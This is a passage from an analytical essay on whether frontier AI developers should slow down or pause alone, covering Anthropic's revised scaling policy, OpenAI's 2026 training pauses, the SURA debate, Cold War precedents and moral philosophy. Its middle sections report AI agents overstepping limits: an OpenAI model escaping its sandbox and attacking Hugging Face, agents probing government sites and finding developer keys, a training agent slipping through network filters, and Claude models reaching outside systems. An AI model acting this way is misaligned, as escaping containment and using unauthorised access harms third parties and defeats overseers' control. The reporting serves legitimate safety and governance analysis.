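- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is conditional. In a stag hunt it could help, because Anthropic is telling rivals that it will not exploit their restraint. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are being careful, so one careless or secretive company releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic makes no promise about a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy.

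Anthropic has revised the text several times since. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, though it doesn't promise to pause in them. It added a statement to this effect in April and described that revision as mostly a clarification.

The definition of "highly capable" has changed more. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Now the definition is met only if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research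 before Anthropic was obliged to delay.

Critics say Anthropic broke a commitment. The company replies that it always expected to revise the policy, and that it changed the rules openly, before its models reached the higher levels. It also says it added the required safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. If that is right, Anthropic didn't violate the old policy while it was in force.

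The critics still have a good point. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment, and its value to others depended on their believing that the company would keep it even when doing so hurt. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do under pressure. If Anthropic can rewrite its promise when it sees the pressure coming, the promise gives the rival little assurance, even if Anthropic is honest about the change.

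### Rivals' clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for competition in their own policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

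Developers seldom know exactly how careful their rivals are, and OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix handle that uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it has proof that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is ahead of them. As written, OpenAI's arrangement seems more robust, but one careless developer could still lead it to lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level.

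The framework also addresses danger during development, with a rule that became relevant in 2026. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, but one with a "Critical" capability needs them while OpenAI is still building it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case.

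A second worry followed on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security standards, as its framework required.

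On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones, and many Astra workloads were waiting for safer environments. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Monitoring alone took about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covered. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also shifting resources towards safety.

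The September pause began with a smaller incident on September 20. An agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again.

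OpenAI announced the pause in training its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. The agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, for instance, though they collected only public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

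OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wider halt began some time after the affected run stopped, so it lasted between six and eleven days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other developers ran as usual throughout. Although the affected run's reward system already penalised such escapes, OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures rather than restart the old one.

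The pauses led to some lasting changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including METR, assess its safeguards from inside the company, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

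### Did any rival slow down?

No public source settles whether a rival slowed because OpenAI had. The closest thing to evidence is *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the September pause in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models reached real systems outside the test environment, whose network isolation an outside partner had set up wrongly. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

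That was a kind of slowdown, but the newspaper presents it as a remedy for Anthropic's own incidents. Two companies had similar accidents in the same summer and both became more careful, and each could easily have done so without hearing about the other. Companies also keep their training schedules secret, so outsiders might not have noticed if a rival sped up to exploit OpenAI's absence.

Even a complete record might show little reaction from rivals. In Gan's main example, rivals don't react at all when one of three evenly matched labs holds back slightly. OpenAI's two pauses add up to at most 25 days, not counting the time its largest run spent on hold, and a competitor may not change its plans for a delay that short.

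Developers also had reason to pause for their own protection, which most arguments about stopping alone leave out. A model that breaks into other companies' computers during training exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry regulators and damage to its own systems. OpenAI could remove much of that danger by stopping, whatever Anthropic or Google did. In this respect the pauses resembled a personal precaution, so it's unsurprising that competition didn't prevent them. A developer gains much less for itself by stopping when its models behave well in training and the danger comes from the industry's overall pace.

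### The turn to pacing

By then, many people in the industry were asking for limits on everyone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They were not asking anybody to slow down, only for slowing down to be possible if it became necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

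The signatories were perhaps more important than the request. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge would be useful in a stag hunt. He wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

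On September 12, Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote, as quoted in CNN's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). Amodei added that progress would still seem fast and that people would have to use the extra time wisely. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

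Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Amodei was changing doctrine. Amodei's essay is compatible with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, in which the company wrote that outside bodies should govern all the relevant frontier developers. But Anthropic's chief executive was now publicly asking for a slower pace, whereas the employees had asked only for the means to achieve one.

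The heads of rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. Altman backed a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), and Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Players in a stag hunt need assurance of this kind, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things. Each gains if the others slow down, so even those who would keep racing regardless have a reason to recommend restraint to everybody.

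The American government was less enthusiastic. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge that Gan expects to change little, followed on September 29. It set no limit on the speed of AI development.

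Amodei published a second essay on the subject on November 30. At about the same time, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate, though OpenAI left the exact thresholds open. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that it said its own pause had hurt it competitively. OpenAI had paused more than any other developer, and its request for a common rule is what one would expect if pausing alone had put it at a disadvantage.

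### Do calls for restraint protect the leaders?

When a leading company asks for limits on AI, people often suspect that it wants to protect its position. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha writes that the familiar response to Amodei's essays is to accuse him of defending Anthropic's market share or frightening the public to slow competitors. The blogger disagrees and sees Amodei as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming.

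That reply is about sincerity, which outsiders can't easily check. Whether a proposal would entrench the leaders or make the world safer depends little on whether the motive behind it is sincere or selfish. It is more useful to ask who would gain from a particular rule.

"Pacing the frontier" could mean slowing every developer down or capping how capable the best models may be. If a follower is six months behind the leader and a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader is today, so the leader keeps its advantage for twice as long. Under a cap, the leader has to wait at the limit while the follower catches up, and the leader's advantage disappears. OpenAI's proposed thresholds are closer to a cap and would bind the leading companies first.

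The cost of safety rules can also favour large firms, even when nobody intends it, because a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford audits, secure facilities and constant monitoring than a small one can. Anthropic acknowledges this in a note to its policy, where it asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That would help a startup but not a well-funded challenger close to the frontier, which is the kind of competitor a leading company has most reason to fear.

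In 2026, OpenAI stopped its own training first and used a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as for the model use it monitored. Both actions count against the suspicion that it only wanted to hold back its rivals. But OpenAI also had security failures to repair and a reputation to restore, so its pauses don't prove that it wants common limits for the public's sake.

### Short pauses and long halts

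No leading developer has yet stopped frontier work for months while its rivals carried on, so nobody knows how quickly rivals would take over what it gave up. A short pause doesn't test this, because customers don't switch suppliers over a two-week gap in training that they can't see, and researchers don't resign over it. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so its rivals had no opening to take its market. A halt of six months or a year would leave it selling old models against newer ones.

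The record is also selective. Developers have tried restraint when it required little sacrifice, as with Anthropic's filters, or when an accident had made continuing look reckless. The one promise that could have forced a long halt was Anthropic's, and the company withdrew it before having to act on it. The cases on record therefore probably make restraint look more durable than it would be under heavier pressure.

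They could also mislead in the other direction. A rival has no reason to respond to a pause that will end before it can change its plans, whereas a long, public halt by a leader would give it time to respond and perhaps embarrass it into doing so. The pause Irving proposed, which a company would end if nobody followed, would be a much better test than anything that has happened so far. It would also put the company's position at risk, which may be why no developer has tried it.

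## Should a developer stop even if the others carry on?

In November 2026, people who agree that advanced AI might kill everyone began arguing in public about whether one developer should stop by itself. The blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute with his essay "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop, whatever it expects its rivals to do. Its worried employees should resign, even those who work on safety. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development even if other countries race on. Alexander objects that people who make these demands have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

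### Alexander's case for keeping the lead

Alexander would prefer a pause to a race. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China would pause too, while the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead.

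In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) sets out the steps of the fallback Alexander wants if no global pause happens. Companies that take alignment seriously would first widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

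So Alexander also wants careful developers to stop while others carry on, but later, and only for as long as their lead lasts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", where a developer stops even though it will fall behind.

Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely, so he expects the fallback to account for a large share of the futures that go well. Calls for a developer to stop alone damage the fallback because companies that dismiss the danger will ignore them, while a company that worries about it might comply and hand over the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks this would also make a global pause less likely.

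The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its version of this argument in June while asking for a way to pause AI development if society could not manage the risks.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) adds that safety precautions are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker calls the views independent.) Decker also thinks it is too early to stop, because AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. In 2019, OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which Decker now finds silly. But OpenAI released the full model nine months later and went on to lead the industry, so holding it back did little harm, even if it was a mistake.

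Decker's other worry is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has succeeded, so a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this kind of worry strange. She thinks people would hardly forget about a technology as valuable as AI, and that stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much. She compares the fear of a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses help in case they never get warm again. This is a good answer to Decker but not to Alexander, who fears that only the careful companies will stop.

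The fallback is worth no more than the time the lead provides. CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If both are right, a careful developer would use up its lead and still release something dangerous, so it would lose little by stopping earlier. The lead is much more valuable if AI systems can do most of the safety research and finish years of work in weeks.

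### What a first step would have to achieve

Stopping alone can still be the right choice if it makes a global pause more likely. Let g be the chance of a global pause if the developer carries on, and d the amount by which stopping raises that chance. Let A be the risk of catastrophe under a global pause. Without one, the risk is C if the developer keeps its lead and C′ if it gives the lead up. Stopping lowers total risk when

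d × (C′ − A) > (1 − g) × (C′ − C)

The left side is the benefit of the extra chance of a pause. The right side is the harm from losing the lead in cases where no pause was coming anyway. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10 percent to begin with, and such a pause would leave a risk of 5 percent:

| Risk if the developer keeps its lead | Risk if it gives the lead up | How much stopping must raise the chance of a global pause |
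|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 26 points |
| 70% | 80% | 12 points |
| 30% | 32% | 7 points |
| 70% | 72% | 3 points |

In the first row, the developer would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to about 36 percent, which is a lot to expect from one company. In the last row, an increase of 3 percentage points would be enough.

Pessimists about alignment should therefore find stopping more attractive. Alexander believes SURA makes sense only to people who hold certain views: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that it uses up valuable time; and that resignations help the campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA might be a good idea even if all four were false, because the list leaves out other possible reasons. The formula allows for one of them. If rivals had been copying the leader and its halt slows them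 down, C′ could be lower than C, in which case stopping would reduce the risk even if nobody followed.

The table also shows that the required increase falls by roughly three quarters if losing the lead does 2 points of harm instead of 10. Alexander's critics have tried to design a pause that keeps that harm small.

### A pause that can end

Irving says Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea and admits this deep in the essay. In the version Irving defends, the company resumes training if no other company pauses, so it need not fall far behind. It can halt only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make models more capable. The company also decides what counts as pausing. It can name the teams and projects that will stop, whereas a rule for the whole industry needs a definition that fits every developer. It can later revise its definition with other companies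 and governments.

Alexander's second choice, an agreement among the careful companies, looks easier to get because no company has to stop first. Irving disagrees, because a company that promises to stop if others do must judge whether they have, usually from ambiguous evidence and a good deal of game theory, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has this weakness.

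Irving's pause only postpones this judgement. After some months, the company has to decide whether its rivals have done enough for it to stay paused. By then it will know how they reacted to a real pause, which is better evidence than anything they said beforehand.

Rivals could also wait for the pause to end. If they know the company will resume after six months, a rival that wants to race whatever the others do can use those months to catch up, while one that was racing only out of fear might stop. Even if it failed, the pause would help show whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

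### How much do the two plans conflict?

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen and that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. He thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because many actions help both the pause and the fallback plan. Winning over the companies on alignment mainly helps the fallback, and educating politicians mainly helps the pause, but each also makes the other plan a little more likely to succeed.

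Mowshowitz also distinguishes between everybody stopping and a few more people stopping. If every safety-minded company and employee left the field at once, the fallback would collapse, but it doesn't follow that one more resignation does harm. He thinks people who quit the major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon resigned in September, a few days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, but nobody has shown that the resignation led to the essay.

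This defence works better for employees than for companies. An engineer is one of thousands, and if one quits, the company will go on much as before. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if one stopped, that would be a large change, and Alexander's warning about the lead would apply in full.

### A plan that every side could adopt

Buterin criticizes the fallback using Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s, Alexander urged people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He praised honest argument as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anybody. In Buterin's view, racing ahead because "we are the good guys" is also symmetric. He compares Alexander's fallback with the plan of a technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. Alexander's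 version is more thoughtful and reluctant, but both plans are to build powerful AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of worse people.

An example from Carlsmith shows what happens if both sides reason this way. Suppose a country thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, and its rival's a 60 percent chance. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too, both to lower the risk and to win. If neither rushed, the risk might eventually be only 10 percent. The rival can hold the same beliefs with the names swapped. Both would then race, each thinking it was protecting the world from the other, even though they can't both be the safer country.

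In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says that he does favour bargaining and would use the fallback only if bargaining failed. He accepts that the careful companies might not agree on a pause, but he doesn't think people should then press the better side to surrender, any more than they should ask Ukraine to. Pace finds the comparison misleading because the better side in the AI race is also building something that could kill everyone.

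If nobody else does the same, a careful developer doesn't make anyone safer by behaving as everyone should. But preparing a fallback in case bargaining fails can itself make bargaining fail. A rival that sees a company widening its lead can't tell whether the company intends to use that lead for safety or to win, and has good reason to speed up either way. Buterin's objection is also much weaker if a developer can prove to outsiders that it is safer. Believing in its own good intentions isn't enough, because its rivals can believe in theirs too. Careless companies would struggle to pass an honest inspection, so inspections favour careful developers in a way that speed doesn't.

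### A pause as a signal to China

Amodei's second essay on pacing, of November 30, led to a similar argument about countries. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, and developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. Unlike the late slowdown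 that the group also recommends, this early pause is meant to bring about an agreement, which requires enough time for talks.

Lifland thinks Amodei relies too heavily on domestic rules. America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years that safety would need, so a slowdown without China would have to end too soon. Alexander's fallback has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Amodei did offer a small step by Anthropic alone. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project put these waiting periods, and a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model), into its forecasting model. All the results are midpoints of wide ranges:

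| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even one a few times longer would be very short.

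None of these measures would provide the years that Lifland considers necessary. If Anthropic's 14 days matter, it is mainly because other companies might copy them or because they give the industry practice at pacing itself. So the case for small steps and the case for an early American pause both depend on how rivals would respond.

### Osgood's graduated steps

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a theory of such responses, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one side could reverse an arms race through a series of small conciliatory steps. It announces each step in advance, explains that the aim is to reduce tension, and invites the other side to do something similar. It then carries out the step on schedule, even without an answer, to show that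 it was not a trick. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side pushes back just enough to restore the balance, then tries again.

Osgood proposed a course between waiting for a treaty and giving up, one that would not leave a country at its enemy's mercy. The country would keep its nuclear weapons throughout, and no single step would seriously weaken it.

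In laboratory games in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues found that people cooperated more with a partner who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. The players risked very little by trusting each other, but the result supports Osgood's advice to announce steps in advance.

SURA is almost the opposite of GRIT, since it begins with the largest possible step and continues however others respond. Irving's pause is closer to Osgood's idea, and so is Anthropic's waiting period if the company lengthens it when others follow. But developers have no equivalent of the nuclear deterrent in Osgood's plan. The nearest thing is a lead over competitors, which shrinks during every pause, so a company could take only a few unanswered steps before losing it.

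### Kennedy's halt to nuclear tests

The best evidence for Osgood's theory came a year later. On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. On August 5, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

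Kennedy's halt probably helped, but the circumstances were also favorable. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that the three countries had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and didn't urgently need another. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode in the 1960s, saw it as a successful trial of the idea behind GRIT, but also noted how little either side gave up militarily in the early moves.

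Earlier attempts had gone less well. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, and the United States and Britain kept testing that summer. All three countries stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union suddenly resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history eight weeks later. A country that stops without a treaty needs to be ready to start again, because its rival may have spent the pause preparing.

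The nuclear arms race continued after the 1963 test ban treaty. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but did so underground. The treaty reduced the fallout that most of the public had feared, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. A pause in the largest AI training runs could similarly do little to slow AI development if developers moved the effort into other research.

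### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, regardless of what other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks and restricted its research to defence. Britain had recently proposed a treaty against these weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and all three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

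The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were merely hiding their research better.

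Stopping first can persuade a rival to sign a treaty without changing what the rival does. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could each tell whether the other had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because such explosions are detectable from thousands of miles away. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like any other laboratory, and the 1972 treaty banning these weapons provided for no inspections. AI development is somewhere in between, because large data centres are hard to hide but a change of algorithm is not.

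Nixon's decision still made sense for the United States. Its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and his advisers worried that American research would make it easier for poorer countries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it didn't let the Soviet Union win the Cold War.

Neither president gave up something he thought might decide the contest. A country that halted AI development for fear of losing control of a superintelligence might be giving up exactly that, at least if the first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, as some people expect. The precedents therefore support small, visible steps that a country can reverse much more than they support stopping and hoping that the others will be ashamed to continue.

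### Is "someone else would build it" an excuse?

Suppose a developer is right that somebody else would build the same thing if it stopped. Carlsmith notes that it might stop anyway, because it has decided that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable even if others are going to do it. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results), but he agrees that building something that might kill everyone looks wrong in that way.

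Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that the man who would otherwise get the job would pursue the research with far more enthusiasm. By taking the job, George would support his family and slow the research down.

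If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought he should refuse, and that a theory on which the question is so easy must be missing something. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, he has hardly any life of his own.

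A critic can reply that George preserves his integrity while others suffer the consequences, since his refusal means the weapons will be ready sooner and may kill more people. This objection is very strong for AI because so many more people could die for the sake of one company's conscience. In the earlier race between a careful and a careless developer, total risk rose from 12.5 to 20 percent if the careful one stopped, which means 600 million more deaths in expectation.

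Williams later answered the charge of self-indulgence by pointing out that someone like George can refuse because of what the weapons do, without thinking about his own purity. That defends George's motives but does nothing for the people who die. A better defence of the careful developer's refusal is that the risk figures are its own estimates, and it stands to make a great deal of money if they are right. George, too, has only the word of a colleague who wants him to take the job. If each developer may risk everyone's life whenever it judges itself safer than the next, nobody else has any say. But if independent experts confirmed the figures, refusing would be very hard to defend.

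### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover considered a similar weapons job in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He distinguished the excuse that somebody else will do the work from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, though the two often go together.

Glover argued that a harm too small to notice still counts as its share of the total. He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes a whole bowl. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

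The same division applies to a company's staff. In the example above, the careful developer has a 50 percent chance of arriving first and a 5 percent chance of disaster if it does, so its own chance of causing the catastrophe is 2.5 percent, or 200 million expected deaths. If 1,000 employees share this equally, each is responsible for 200,000 expected deaths, which is not negligible.

But a bandit who stays at home saves 100 beans, because no other bandit takes his place. If a company can replace an engineer within a month, her resignation removes far less than a thousandth of the danger. It might even add to the danger if the replacement cares less about safety, which is why Alexander doesn't want worried employees to quit. Glover saw the difference between these cases, and accepted that the replacement excuse can sometimes succeed if only results matter. He warned that people who use it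 tend to overlook side effects, such as how their participation encourages others. An engineer whose resignation would go unnoticed has a reasonable excuse for staying, but a chief executive or a famous scientist has a weaker one, because rivals, governments and the public would all respond to their leaving.

### Parfit on morality and the prisoner's dilemma

Derek Parfit showed in "Prudence, Morality, and the Prisoner's Dilemma" (1979) that good motives don't always prevent a destructive race. In one case, two parents who can't communicate must each choose between sparing their own child some harm and sparing the other's child a greater harm. Most people think parents should put their own children first. If both do, both children end up worse off than if each parent had helped the other's child. By following ordinary morality, the parents have defeated its aims, just as self-interested people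 defeat their own in the prisoner's dilemma. Parfit suggested that in such cases people should do what would be best for all their children if everyone did it.

Two governments that race to protect their own citizens are in much the same position as these parents. The comparison fits safety-minded companies less well, because they say they all want a good future for humanity. They disagree about which of them is most likely to bring it about. Evidence could settle that disagreement, but the parents would face their dilemma even if they agreed on every fact.

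In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. Developers who all carry on because the others would are making the same excuse as the two shooters.

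It is clear what the gunmen should have done together, but less clear what one of them should do if the other is certain to fire. Putting the gun down wouldn't save the victim. Parfit recognised this limit, and under his principle, people should do their part in a joint effort only when they believe that enough others will do theirs. A developer facing rivals who will never stop could therefore accept Parfit's argument and keep building.

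A developer could not carry on with a clear conscience while also helping to keep the race going. If it argues that someone else would build the technology anyway, it is making a prediction about its rivals, and a leading developer has some influence over whether that prediction comes true. It can say publicly on what terms it would stop, let outsiders check its claim to be safer, and support a rule that binds everyone. If it lobbies against such a rule, it is helping to create the competition it uses to justify continuing.

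## Which comparisons fit a shared danger better?

A seat belt works whatever other drivers do, but many ordinary precautions depend on other people. A sprinkler in one apartment can't put out a fire that started next door, and a hockey player who puts on a helmet may give opponents a slight edge. People have had decades to find out what helps in cases like these, so these examples may be better guides to AI than the seat belt.

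Each case can be compared with frontier AI on four points: who gets hurt, whether one party reduces the danger by holding back, whether holding back puts that party at a disadvantage, and what, if anything, solved the problem. With frontier AI, everyone gets hurt, including the developer responsible. A developer that stops alone lowers total risk somewhat, or perhaps raises it, and gives up its competitive position. Nobody has solved the problem yet.

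### Hockey helmets

In 1969, an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Newsweek predicted that players would still choose not to wear helmets. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey promised to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) retold the story in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* and noted that television viewers could see Awrey wasn't wearing one.

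A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains why hockey players go without helmets. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which helps the team win. Once the opponents take off their helmets too, the advantage disappears and everyone is left with the risk. According to the column, players who skate bareheaded almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

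The evidence in Schelling's paper is thinner than that. It comes from Newsweek, which listed performance, vanity and fear of ridicule among the players' reasons for not wearing helmets. But a rule helps with vanity too. Schelling notes that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Investors may similarly think that an AI developer that pauses alone has fallen behind or lost control of a model. They couldn't draw either conclusion if every developer had to pause.

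The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for players who joined after that date. Most players were wearing them by then, so the rule completed a change that was already under way.

The column also suggests that the rules people support may reveal more about what they value than their individual choices do. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, and Barnett likewise infers from the labs' speed that they think the danger is small. By the same reasoning, a player who goes without a helmet doesn't much mind head injuries, yet he votes for the helmet rule. The secrecy of the ballot matters, though. AI executives have endorsed a slower pace in public, where doing so also makes them look responsible. A secret vote on a binding rule would be better evidence, because someone determined to race would have no reason to vote for a rule that stopped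 them too.

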